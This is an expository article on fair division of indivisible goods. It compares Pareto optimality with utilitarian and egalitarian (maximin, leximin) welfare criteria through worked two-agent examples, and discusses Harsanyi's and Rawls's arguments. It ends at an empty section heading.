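# Pareto optimality, utilitarian and egalitarian welfare compared in small resource-allocation examples

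## What do the criteria compare?

Fair division is the study of how to share goods among people, or other parties, who value them differently. It draws on welfare economics and social choice theory to judge when one outcome is better for a group than another. Two criteria recur throughout the subject. The utilitarian criterion ranks outcomes by the members' total benefit, and the egalitarian criterion, which economists also call maximin, ranks them by the benefit to the worst-off member. Pareto optimality is a weaker test, which an outcome passes if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Many outcomes usually pass, so a group needs a further criterion to choose one, and the outcome with the highest total is often not the one with the highest minimum. When there are only a few goods, one can list every possible division and see exactly where the two criteria give different results.

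### Agents, goods and allocations

The agents are the parties who receive goods. The goods are indivisible, meaning each must go whole to one agent. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, contrasts a cake, which can be cut anywhere, with a book, which is of little use in pieces. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, give course seats, housing units and offices as examples. Agents value goods or are indifferent to them. The survey *Algorithmic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2022) calls items that agents would pay to avoid "chores".

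An allocation assigns every good to exactly one agent, so no good is shared or left over. The goods that agent i receives under allocation A form a bundle, A(i), which may be empty. Allocations involve no payments.

Each of the m goods can go to any of the n agents, wherever the other goods go, so there are n to the power m possible allocations. Two agents and two goods have 4 allocations, three agents and two goods have 9, two agents and three goods have 8, and four agents and four goods have 256. The number grows quickly as goods are added. Two agents and twenty goods have 1,048,576 allocations, and ten agents and twenty goods have 10 to the power 20.

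Small cases are practical because one can check every allocation. If there are only four or nine, a statement such as "this one has the largest total" needs no theorem or algorithm. A computer can do the same for somewhat larger cases. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2024) includes the code for a program that searches the allocations of a three-agent instance and lists those that pass a particular fairness test.

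Small examples can also help us test moral principles. In *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen (1979) distinguishes two ways of criticising a moral principle, beyond asking whether it appeals on its face. In a "prior-principle critique", we test the principle against something more general. In a "case-implication critique", we take a particular case in which the principle has stark results and ask whether we can accept them. A table of four allocations can provide a very stark case. A single example can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that the largest total always goes with the best possible minimum. Examples can't prove such a claim, though, because two criteria might agree on a hundred small examples and still disagree on the next.

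### From bundles to utilities

Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every bundle the agent might receive. A larger number means the agent is better off with that bundle. Defining utility on bundles assumes that agents care only about what they themselves receive. Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues (2006), in *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, give network connections as an exception, since a connection loses value to each user when too many others have one.

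The simplest utility functions are additive, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the goods in it. An agent who values one good at 9 and another at 4 then values the pair at 13. Many real goods do not combine this way. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth far more together than apart, and a second copy of a book is worth almost nothing. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, describe additive utility as suitable where combining goods produces no "synergy effects". In one of their examples, an agent values one resource at 4, another at 2, and the two together at 17, which is 11 more than the sum of the separate values. Another agent values the resources at 2 and 6 and the pair at 7, one less than the sum.

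Chevaleyre and colleagues generalize this into a way of writing utilities. They give every set of goods a coefficient, and a bundle's value is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets it contains. For the agent with the synergy, the coefficients are 4 and 2 for the single goods and 11 for the pair. Utility is additive when every coefficient for two or more goods is zero. With twenty goods, an additive function takes twenty numbers, whereas a full table of bundles, as Endriss notes, can have over a million entries. Additivity is a simplification, and recent research goes well beyond it. *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025), for example, covers agents for whom one more good can make a bundle worse.

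The next example has two agents and two goods, a and b, with additive utilities. Agent 1 values a at 9 and b at 4, while agent 2 values a at 4 and b at 1. The four allocations are as follows.

| Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Utility vector | Ordered utility vector | Sum | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | nothing | (13, 0) | (0, 13) | 13 | 0 |
| a | b | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | 10 | 1 |
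| b | a | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| nothing | a and b | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The third column holds each allocation's utility vector, which lists the agents' utilities starting with agent 1. The fourth holds the ordered utility vector, which sorts the same numbers from lowest to highest and so no longer shows which agent has which utility. For example, (9, 1) becomes (1, 9), where the first entry is the utility of the worst-off agent, in this case agent 2. An allocation in Endriss's notes gives three agents utilities of 10, 28 and 25, which sort to (10, 25, 28), so the third agent's utility moves into second place.

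### The criteria and their rankings

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. The utilitarian criterion ranks allocations by the sum of the agents' utilities. The egalitarian criterion ranks them by the lowest utility. Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", compares the lowest utilities first, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. One allocation Lorenz dominates another if, for every number k, its k worst-off agents together have at least as much utility as the k worst-off agents in the other, and for some k they have more. This sum is the lowest utility when k = 1 and the total utility when k is the number of agents.

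In the two-good example, the utilitarian criterion ranks the allocations by the column of sums. Giving everything to agent 1 ranks first, with a sum of 13. Giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 ranks second with 10, the reverse ranks third with 8, and giving everything to agent 2 ranks last with 5.

Leximin compares the lowest utilities first. These are 4 in (4, 4), 1 in (9, 1), and 0 in both (13, 0) and (0, 5), so (4, 4) ranks first and (9, 1) second. Leximin breaks the tie between the other two by comparing their second-lowest utilities, 13 and 5, so (13, 0) ranks third and (0, 5) last.

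The two criteria rank the top three allocations in opposite orders. The utilitarian order is (13, 0), (9, 1), (4, 4), while the leximin order is (4, 4), (9, 1), (13, 0). Both rank the remaining allocation last. The disagreement is not about the facts, since both rankings use the same four pairs of numbers. Moving from (4, 4) to (9, 1) gives agent 1 five more units and leaves agent 2 with three fewer. Under the utilitarian criterion, this is a net gain of two. Under leximin, it is worse because the minimum falls from 4 to 1, regardless of agent 1's gain.

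Of these criteria, only Pareto optimality depends on which agent has which utility. The others use sums or minimums, so they give the same verdict whether or not the utility vector is sorted. When sorted, the first and last rows of the table are (0, 13) and (0, 5), so the first looks at least as good in every position. But moving from the last row to the first takes 5 units of utility from agent 2, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

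These ideas are older than their application to indivisible goods. Pareto optimality is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and Jeremy Bentham and the classical utilitarians sought to maximise the sum of happiness. Lorenz dominance comes from the curve that the American economist Max Lorenz used to plot how much of a country's wealth the poorest share of its population holds. The concern for the worst-off owes its modern standing to the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). However, Sen points out that Rawls measured advantage in "primary goods", such as rights and income, and that others restated the principle in terms of utility.

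### What a list of utilities leaves out

The criteria use only the numbers in the completed table, so who received which good matters only through the utilities it produced. Sen calls this view, that a state of affairs can be judged entirely from the utilities in it, welfarism. Utilitarianism is a special case that judges by the sum of utilities, and judging by the worst-off person's utility is another. Work on indivisible goods uses the term slightly more narrowly. Celine and colleagues define a "welfarist rule" as one that chooses an allocation that maximises some function of the agents' utilities, where the function never falls when an agent's utility rises.

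*Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, splits this strong assumption into two conditions. The first is that two allocations are equally good if every agent is indifferent between them. This excludes any feature of an allocation that does not affect utility, such as whether it leaves people more freedom. The second is that the ranking of two allocations depends only on the utilities in those two. Suppose that agent 2 in the two-good example valued the pair of goods at 50 because of a synergy between them. The vectors (9, 1) and (4, 4) would not change, so neither would their ranking, even though agent 2 would have a much stronger interest in getting both goods. This condition excludes facts about the agents themselves, such as a disability, unless the utilities already reflect them.

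A utility vector does not show whether one agent envies another. At (4, 4) the two agents have equal utility, but agent 1 holds b, which it values at 4, and would prefer agent 2's item, a, which it values at 9. The vector records only how much each agent values its own bundle, so checking for envy requires the utility functions.

### Adding and comparing across agents

The table also assumes that we can compare different agents' utilities, which economists have argued over for much longer. The entry 10 in the column of sums adds agent 1's 9 to agent 2's 1, and the entry 4 in the last column treats the two agents at (4, 4) as equally well off. Neither step follows from the agents' preferences. We can learn from agent 1's preferences that a is better than b for agent 1, and perhaps by how much, but not how agent 1's satisfaction with b compares with agent 2's satisfaction with a. Endriss gives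 the example of one person who likes chocolate and another who likes pumpkin pie, and suggests it may make little sense to ask which of them likes their favourite more.

The criteria differ in the comparisons they need. *Social Choice Theory*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, separates comparisons of levels (whether one person is at least as well off as another) from comparisons of units (how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss). The egalitarian criterion and leximin need comparisons of levels to identify who is worst off. The utilitarian criterion needs comparisons of units, because preferring (9, 1) to (4, 4) requires knowing that agent 1's gain of 5 outweighs agent 2's loss of 3, whichever agent was better off to begin with. Lorenz dominance needs both, because it first identifies the worst-off agents and then adds up their utilities.

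Whether utility can legitimately be compared between people depends on what utility is. If it is pleasure, the comparisons are hard to justify because each person can feel only their own. They are easier to justify if utility is a measure of resources or some other good that an outsider can observe. An intermediate view takes utility to be the satisfaction of desires, and sets everyone's best attainable outcome at one level and everyone's worst at another. This gives the comparisons some empirical content, but it has problems with people who have expensive tastes or have learned to want little. How utility is compared matters because changing one agent's scale can change which allocation comes out best.

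Lionel Robbins, a British economist, pressed the objection to interpersonal comparisons of utility in 1932, and a generation of welfare economists tried to do without them. That left only the Pareto principle, which could seldom rank public policies because most of them help some people and hurt others. Kenneth Arrow then proved in 1951 that no general method of ranking three or more alternatives from people's preference orderings alone can satisfy a few seemingly mild conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to allow interpersonal comparisons again. The utilitarian, egalitarian, leximin and Lorenz criteria all rely on such comparisons. Pareto optimality does not need them, because it only compares each agent's utility in one allocation with the same agent's utility in another.

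## Which allocations are Pareto optimal?

An allocation is a poor choice if some other allocation would help one agent and hurt nobody. Allocation B Pareto dominates allocation A if every agent has at least as much utility under B as under A and at least one agent has more. A is Pareto optimal if no allocation dominates it.

Reasonable procedures can produce dominated allocations. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (Aziz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two agents take turns picking from four goods. Agent 1 picks first and last, agent 2 picks second and third, and each always takes the remaining good it values most. Their utilities are 5 and 3. If they swapped bundles, their utilities would be 6 and 8, so this allocation is not Pareto optimal.

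We test an allocation by comparing its utility vector with each of the others, agent by agent. The vectors in the two-good example are (13, 0), (9, 1), (4, 4) and (0, 5).

- (13, 0) passes because every other allocation gives agent 1 less than 13.
- (9, 1) passes because only (13, 0) gives agent 1 at least 9, and it leaves agent 2 with 0 instead of 1.
- (4, 4) passes because only (0, 5) gives agent 2 at least 4, and it leaves agent 1 with 0 instead of 4.
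- (0, 5) passes because every other allocation gives agent 2 less than 5.

All four allocations are Pareto optimal. In this order, agent 1's utility falls at every step and agent 2's rises, so any move from one allocation to another helps one agent and hurts the other.

### What the test can't decide

The test uses the numbers only to determine which of two bundles an agent prefers. If we replaced agent 1's 13, 9, 4 and 0 with 1000, 12, 11 and 0, the same four allocations would pass. Endriss notes that simple preference orders are enough.

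The orders must rank bundles, though, not just single goods. Suppose agent 1 values three goods at 5, 4 and 1, agent 2 values them at 5, 1 and 4, and agent 1 gets the first good while agent 2 gets the other two. The utilities are (5, 5), and no other allocation dominates this one. If the values were instead 5, 4 and 3 for agent 1 and 9, 1 and 4 for agent 2, each agent would still rank the single goods as before, but swapping bundles would raise the utilities from (5, 5) to (7, 9), so the original allocation would no longer be Pareto optimal.

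The Pareto test can't rank the allocations that pass it. If two Pareto optimal allocations have different utility vectors, some agent prefers the first and another prefers the second. Choosing between them requires comparisons between agents, which the test doesn't make.

### The largest total always passes

Endriss and colleagues define Pareto optimality slightly differently. They call an allocation Pareto optimal if no other allocation has a larger sum of utilities while leaving every agent at least as well off. The two definitions are equivalent because, when nobody loses, the sum rises exactly when somebody gains.

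Every allocation with the largest sum of utilities is Pareto optimal. Aziz and colleagues give a short proof. If allocation B dominates allocation A, then no agent's utility is lower under B and at least one agent's is higher, so B has a larger sum than A. An allocation with the largest sum therefore cannot be dominated. A maximin allocation, which has the largest minimum utility, is not always Pareto optimal.

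The proof also works for weighted sums, in which we multiply each agent's utility by a positive weight before adding. If B dominates A, no term in the sum is lower under B and at least one is higher, so A can't have the largest weighted sum.

The weights must be greater than zero. Suppose agent 1 in the two-good example placed no value on b, and we gave agent 2 a weight of zero. Giving both goods to agent 1 would yield (9, 0), and giving b to agent 2 would yield (9, 1). These tie on the weighted sum, yet the second dominates the first. When a weight is zero, we can be sure only of weak Pareto optimality, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes. An allocation is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative makes every agent better off.

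### Pareto optima that no weights select

The converse is false for indivisible goods. An allocation can be Pareto optimal without having the largest weighted sum for any choice of weights, so choosing among Pareto optimal allocations is not always just a matter of deciding how much each agent counts.

In the two-good example, agent 1 has a weight of 1 and agent 2 has a weight of w. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so this covers every case in which both are positive.

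| Utility vector | Weighted sum | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 0) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| (9, 1) | 9 + w | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| (4, 4) | 4 + 4w | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| (0, 5) | 5w | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

No weight w gives (9, 1) the largest weighted sum. For (9, 1) to match (13, 0), 9 + w must be at least 13, so w must be at least 4. For it to match (4, 4), 9 + w must be at least 4 + 4w, so w can be at most 5/3. No number satisfies both conditions. The largest weighted sum belongs to (13, 0) when w is below 9/4, to (4, 4) when w is between 9/4 and 4, and to (0, 5) when w is above 4.

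We can see why by plotting each vector as a point, with agent 1's utility on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards, at a slope that depends on the weights, until it touches the last point. The line from (13, 0) to (4, 4) passes above (9, 1), so whatever the weights, the sliding line reaches at least one of (13, 0) and (4, 4) after it reaches (9, 1).

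In optimisation with several objectives, a Pareto optimal point is called "supported" if some weighted sum selects it and "unsupported" otherwise (*ParetoChat*, 2026). Unsupported points are common in problems with whole-number choices. They may be the majority, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019). *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) reports that their number may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

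Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities can miss the allocation that an egalitarian wants. For the agents who value three goods at 5, 4, 1 and 5, 1, 4, the egalitarian criterion picks (5, 5), while two other allocations give (9, 4) and (4, 9). If w is the second agent's weight relative to the first's, (5, 5) matches (9, 4) only when w is at least 4, and matches (4, 9) only when w is at most 1/4. No w meets both conditions, so no weighting selects the equal allocation.

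Picking orders do better than weights in this respect. Aziz and colleagues point out that, with additive utilities, every Pareto optimal allocation results from some picking order. In the two-good example, (9, 1) results when agent 1 picks first and agent 2 second. But some orders lead to dominated allocations, as the four-good example from Aziz and colleagues shows.

Weights are also enough to select any Pareto optimum if each agent must receive exactly one good, because sufficiently unequal weights can reproduce the effect of letting the agents choose one after another (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Characterizing Pareto Optima*). With one good each, only (9, 1) and (4, 4) would remain in the two-good example, and (9, 1) would have the higher weighted sum for any w below 5/3.

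### Lotteries and divisible goods

If the agents can use a lottery, (9, 1) is no longer Pareto optimal. Suppose they choose (13, 0) with probability 5/9 and (4, 4) with probability 4/9. Agent 1's expected utility is (5/9 × 13) + (4/9 × 4) = 81/9 = 9, and agent 2's is 4/9 × 4 = 16/9. Agent 1 expects as much as it has at (9, 1) and agent 2 expects more, so the lottery dominates (9, 1). If the probability of (13, 0) is 2/3 instead, the expected utilities are 10 and 4/3, and both agents do better than at (9, 1).

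Dividing good a would have the same effect. Starting from (9, 1), agent 1 could trade 4/9 of a for all of b. Agent 1 would give up 4/9 × 9 = 4 and receive 4, while agent 2 would give up 1 and receive 4/9 × 4 = 16/9. When goods are indivisible, this trade is impossible, and swapping all of a for b would leave agent 1 five units worse off.

The trade works because (9, 1) gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, although agent 1 values a at only 9/4 times what agent 2 does, and b at 4 times. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, show that when two agents have additive utilities and can share goods, every Pareto optimal allocation has a threshold for the ratio of agent 1's value to agent 2's. Goods with a ratio above the threshold go to agent 1, goods below it go to agent 2, and only goods exactly at it can be shared. A threshold below 9/4 gives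 agent 1 both goods, one between 9/4 and 4 gives it only b, and one above 4 gives it neither, so no threshold gives agent 1 only a.

The allocation with the largest weighted sum also changes at these values of w. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, state the general result that an allocation maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights if and only if no lottery dominates it. The earlier proof about weighted sums, applied to expected utilities, shows that no lottery dominates such an allocation. For the converse, lotteries fill in the space between the points on the graph, which gives a shape with flat sides and no dents. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) includes a proof that every Pareto optimal point of such a shape maximises some weighted sum with positive weights.

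Even when goods are divisible, a Pareto optimal allocation may not maximise any weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, since utilities may be curved. Che and colleagues give an example with two divisible goods. Agent 1's utility is its share of the first good, and agent 2's is the square root of its share of the first plus its share of the second. Giving the first good to agent 1 and the second to agent 2 is Pareto optimal, with utilities (1, 1). But moving a ten-thousandth of the first good to agent 2 would lower agent 1's utility by only 0.0001 and raise agent 2's by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio is higher still for smaller amounts. However small agent 2's positive weight is, moving a small enough amount raises the weighted sum, so no positive weights select (1, 1). Che and colleagues prove that maximising in rounds can still reach every such point. Here, the first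 round would maximise agent 1's utility alone, and the second would break the ties with positive weights on both agents.

The lottery with expected utilities of 9 and 16/9 dominates (9, 1) in expected utility, but a cautious agent 2 might object to counting this against (9, 1), since the lottery leaves it with nothing more often than not. The comparison also depends on how much the agents value each bundle, not just how they rank them. If the goods overlapped and agent 1 valued the pair at 9.5 instead of 13, its ranking of bundles would be the same, but no lottery would dominate (9, 1).

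### A minimum requirement

Mackenzie and Suzuki call Pareto optimality a minimal condition of efficiency because it imposes no social objective. Anyone who chooses a dominated allocation has to explain to some agent why it has less than it could have had with no other agent worse off. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) gives the extreme example of throwing all the goods away, which would leave no envy but waste everything. When every good must go to someone, waste occurs when the wrong agents hold the goods, as in the picking example.

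Most economists accept the condition on these grounds. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) reports that they normally expect any reasonable notion of social welfare to respect unanimous preferences. In the best-known challenge, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) argues that this principle can conflict with individual rights. The example involves one copy of a scandalous book, a prude and a more eager neighbour. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let the neighbour do so. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it than leave it unread. If each person decides about their own reading, the neighbour reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude did. This conflict depends on people caring about what others read, so it does not arise here, where each agent's utility depends only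 on its own bundle.

A more common complaint is that the condition is too easy to meet. Endriss calls it both "very convincing" and "very weak", and notes that giving everything to one agent is Pareto optimal if that agent always gains from having more. In the two-good example, (0, 5) is Pareto optimal even though the utilitarian and leximin criteria both rank it last. Sen (1999) objects in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Pareto efficiency "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues".

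Iyer and Huhns (2009), in *Negotiation criteria for multiagent resource allocation*, view Pareto optimality more favourably. They imagine 100 apples, which one agent values at $1 each and another at $2. Every split is Pareto optimal, but only giving all the apples to the second agent achieves the largest total value, $200. They argue that the Pareto condition preserves some justice because it protects the status quo, so no agent has to give up apples merely to raise the total. However, this protects an agent who starts with all 100 apples as much as one who starts with a fair share.

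The usual reply to the complaint is that nobody should have treated Pareto optimality as sufficient. Endriss wants allocations to be at least Pareto optimal, then uses stronger criteria to choose among them. Sen's criticism is compatible with this, since he objects to the welfare economics that often went no further than Pareto efficiency. He concludes that social judgements that go further need another criterion, which Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had begun to explore in 1938 and 1947.

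## When do the largest total and the best minimum disagree?

The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria both go further than the Pareto test by reducing each utility vector to a single number. If uᵢ(A) is agent i's utility under allocation A and there are n agents, the utilitarian criterion uses the sum u₁(A) + … + uₙ(A), and the egalitarian criterion uses the minimum min{u₁(A), …, uₙ(A)}. For a fixed group, maximising the sum also maximises the average. The criteria conflict when no allocation has both the largest sum and the largest minimum.

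### The smallest conflict

One good is not enough for a conflict. If agent 1 values it at 9 and agent 2 at 4, the possible utility vectors are (9, 0) and (0, 4). The sum favours agent 1, but the minimum is 0 either way, so (9, 0) has both the largest sum and the largest minimum available. The same is true whenever there are fewer goods than agents and an empty bundle is worth 0, because someone always goes without. (Leximin would break the tie by looking above the minimum.)

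The criteria can conflict when there are two agents and two goods. In the two-good example, (13, 0) has the largest sum, but (4, 4) has the largest minimum.

Suppose two agents with additive utilities divide two goods, and each good has a positive value to both agents. If agent 1 values both goods more than agent 2 does, giving agent 1 everything produces the largest total but a minimum of 0. Giving each agent one good produces a positive minimum, so the largest total and the best minimum require different allocations.

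The two criteria agree when agent 1 values a more than agent 2 does and agent 2 values b more than agent 1 does. Giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 then produces the largest sum. Swapping the items would leave agent 1 with less utility than agent 2 had before, and agent 2 with less than agent 1 had before, so the minimum would fall. Giving both items to one agent would lower the minimum to 0. For example, if agent 2 valued b at 6 instead of 1, the four vectors would be (13, 0), (9, 6), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and both criteria would choose (9, 6).

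With two goods and additive utilities, the largest total and the best minimum can conflict only if one agent values both goods more than the other does. Whether they conflict depends on the scale used for each agent's utilities, since doubling all of one agent's numbers can create or remove a conflict.

Synergies between items can create other conflicts. Endriss and Maudet's *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* describes Bob and Mary dividing a bottle of wine and an empty glass. Bob values the glass at 3, the wine at 12 and the pair at 15. Mary values the glass at 5, the wine at 7 and the pair at 17, five more than the separate values combined.

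| Bob receives | Mary receives | Utilities (Bob, Mary) | Sum | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | glass and wine | (0, 17) | 17 | 0 |
| glass | wine | (3, 7) | 10 | 3 |
| wine | glass | (12, 5) | 17 | 5 |
| glass and wine | nothing | (15, 0) | 15 | 0 |

Here (12, 5) has the largest minimum and ties for the largest sum. If Mary valued the pair at 18, the largest sum would come from giving her everything, even though Bob values the wine more than she does. The utilitarian and egalitarian criteria would then conflict.

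The table also shows that the outcome with the best minimum is not always the most equal one. The gap between Bob and Mary is 4 at (3, 7) and 7 at (12, 5), but (12, 5) is better by the egalitarian criterion because the worse-off person has 5 instead of 3.

### Why the choices differ

When utilities are additive, the total is the sum of each good's value to whoever receives it, so it is largest when each good goes to the agent who values it most. Agent 1 gets a because 9 is more than 4, and b because 4 is more than 1. Agent 1 already has a and agent 2 has nothing, but this doesn't affect who gets b.

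Under the egalitarian criterion, the goods can't be assigned separately, because whether agent 2 needs b depends on whether it has a. But only the minimum counts. If agent 1 valued a at 9,000 instead of 9, the four vectors would be (9004, 0), (9000, 1), (4, 4) and (0, 5), and (4, 4) would still be the egalitarian choice.

Payments would remove the conflict. If utility were measured in money and the agents could pay each other, agent 1 could take both goods and pay agent 2 half of the 13 units, leaving each with 6.5. This keeps the largest total and gives a better minimum than (4, 4). In general, when utility can move freely between agents, the largest minimum comes from maximising the total and then sharing it equally. Without payments, agents who bargain may not reach the largest total. Endriss and Maudet describe an agent who holds a single resource that another agent values more. Handing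 it over would increase the total, but the holder has no reason to agree.

### Diminishing marginal utility

Endriss illustrates the problem with the utilitarian criterion by comparing two outcomes for two agents. The criterion ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above utilities of 50 and 50 because the total is only one unit larger, even though one agent has nothing.

A utilitarian can answer that choosing the larger total looks worse than it is because we tend to read the utilities as money. Most people gain less from an extra dollar as they get richer, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars. A utility of 101 requires $10,201, while a utility of 50 requires $2,500, so the choice is between $10,201 for one person and $5,000 shared equally between two. If the total were fixed at $5,000, giving it all to one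 person would produce a utility of about 71, while sharing it equally would produce a total of 100, so the utilitarian would share it. On this view, the utilities already reflect the case for equality, and giving extra weight to the worse-off agent counts it twice.

Diminishing marginal utility is a good reply to someone who confuses utility with money, but it doesn't make the two criteria agree. In the two-good example, utilities are additive, so b adds 4 to agent 1's utility whether or not agent 1 has a. Suppose instead that b added only 0.5 once agent 1 had a, so that the pair was worth 9.5. The largest sum would then be 10, at (9, 1), while (4, 4) would still have a sum of 8. Maximizing the sum would now give agent 2 a utility of 1 instead of 0, which is still less than the minimum of 4 under the egalitarian criterion.

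Rawls (1999) raises a more general worry about relying on this reply. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, he objects that the assumptions utilitarians use to reach acceptable conclusions may be only probably true, or even doubtful. He prefers to build protections such as equal liberties into the principles themselves, so that they don't depend on a calculation.

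### Harsanyi's arguments for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for ranking outcomes by the sum. According to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2016), he sketched one in a few lines of a 1953 paper and presented the other in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

The 1953 argument imagines someone choosing between societies without knowing which person they will be. Harsanyi assumes that they have an equal chance of being each person and that they maximise expected utility. In the two-good example, the chooser has a probability of 1/2 of being each agent, so the expected utilities are:

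- (13, 0): ½ × 13 + ½ × 0 = 6.5
- (9, 1): ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5
- (4, 4): ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4
- (0, 5): ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5

The expected utility is always the sum divided by the number of agents, so the chooser ranks the allocations exactly as a utilitarian does.

A cautious person would still take an even chance of 13 or nothing over a certain 4 if the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which Harsanyi uses. We estimate these utilities from a person's choices between lotteries, so they already reflect any caution the person has. If agent 1's utilities are 0 for nothing, 4 for b and 13 for both goods, then agent 1 is indifferent between having b for certain and having a 4/13 chance of both goods. An even chance of both is better than a 4/13 chance, so agent 1 would take it over b.

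Rawls replied that such utilities mainly express attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, answered that the utilities show how much people care about things. Someone who pays $5 for a 1/1000 chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because they badly need a large sum.

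This answer works better for one person's choices than for choices between people. Behind the veil, the gamble is between being agent 1 with both goods and being agent 2 with nothing, and we can't compare those outcomes using either agent's own choices between lotteries. Harsanyi tries to make the comparison by having the chooser imagine living in each person's circumstances with that person's tastes. He argues that the comparison has a definite meaning because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, though he accepts that in practice we often get it wrong.

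Harsanyi's 1955 argument, now known as the aggregation theorem, doesn't need a veil of ignorance. As Karni and Weymark (2024) state it, the theorem assumes that each individual's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that a Pareto condition links them. In the version in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) writes this as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where aᵢ is person i's weight and the constant b doesn't affect the ranking.

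An egalitarian has to give up one of these assumptions, as the two-good example shows. Consider a lottery with a 3/4 chance of (13, 0) and a 1/4 chance of (0, 5). Agent 1's expected utility is 9.75 and agent 2's is 1.25, so both prefer the lottery to (9, 1). Suppose the egalitarian scores each outcome by its minimum utility and averages the scores, weighted by probability. The lottery scores 0, because one agent gets 0 in each outcome, while (9, 1) scores 1. The egalitarian therefore chooses (9, 1) even though both agents prefer the lottery, which violates the Pareto condition.

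The egalitarian could instead calculate each agent's expected utility first and then take the minimum. The lottery now scores 1.25 and beats (9, 1). But (13, 0) and (0, 5) each score 0, while a fair coin toss between them gives expected utilities of 6.5 and 2.5, so it scores 2.5. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. Many egalitarians would give up this assumption, since the coin toss gives each agent a chance of a positive utility, while choosing either outcome directly gives one agent no chance. The theorem is a strong argument against maximin only for those who think that society's preferences should follow the same rules as an individual's.

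Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't select (13, 0), because it doesn't fix the weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that some people could count more than others. If agent 1 has a weight of 1 and agent 2 has a weight between 9/4 and 4, the best allocation is (4, 4). The theorem does exclude (9, 1), which no positive weights select. Justifying the plain sum over other weighted sums requires a further argument for impartiality, such as the one from equal chances behind the veil.

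### Rawls's argument for the minimum

Rawls also asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but he argues that they would accept the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. He explains this choice by analogy with the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

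Rawls thinks this rule is reasonable only in special circumstances. According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepts that equal probabilities would be sensible if the people behind the veil used probabilities at all, but objects to using probabilities without evidence for them. Rawls adds that his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so people have little reason to try for more, and that the alternatives might lead to intolerable institutions, such as slavery.

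These conditions fit the two-good example badly. An agent with a utility of 0 has received neither good, which may be far from intolerable. It is also hard to say that agents care little about anything above 4 when agent 1 gains 9 more units from having both goods. If agent 1 cared little about the extra good, its utility for the pair would be close to 4.

The example doesn't refute Rawls, though, because he never meant his principle to apply to such cases. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, and he measured people's prospects in primary goods instead of utility. He also combined it with principles that guarantee equal liberties and fair opportunities.

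Rawls illustrates a difficulty with maximin using a sequence of choices that we can write as (0, n) or (1/n, 1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Maximin always selects the second. When n is 2, this means choosing (½, 1) over (0, 2), which might be reasonable. When n is 100, it means giving up 99 units for one party to gain a hundredth of a unit for the other. Rawls concedes that the rule becomes irrational at some point in the sequence, and that the difference principle faces a similar objection. Part of his answer is that such choices don't arise in real societies, where institutions limit how far people's prospects can vary independently.

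When we divide indivisible goods, a tiny gain for the worst-off agent can require a large loss for another. Suppose agent 1 values good a at 0.01 and good b at 0, while agent 2 values a at 99 and b at 1. Giving both goods to agent 2 yields utilities (0, 100), and giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 yields (0.01, 1). Under the egalitarian criterion, the second allocation is better. Anyone using this criterion to divide goods can't rely on Rawls's defence that such cases don't arise in practice, and must either accept this result or use a less extreme criterion.

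### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's reply

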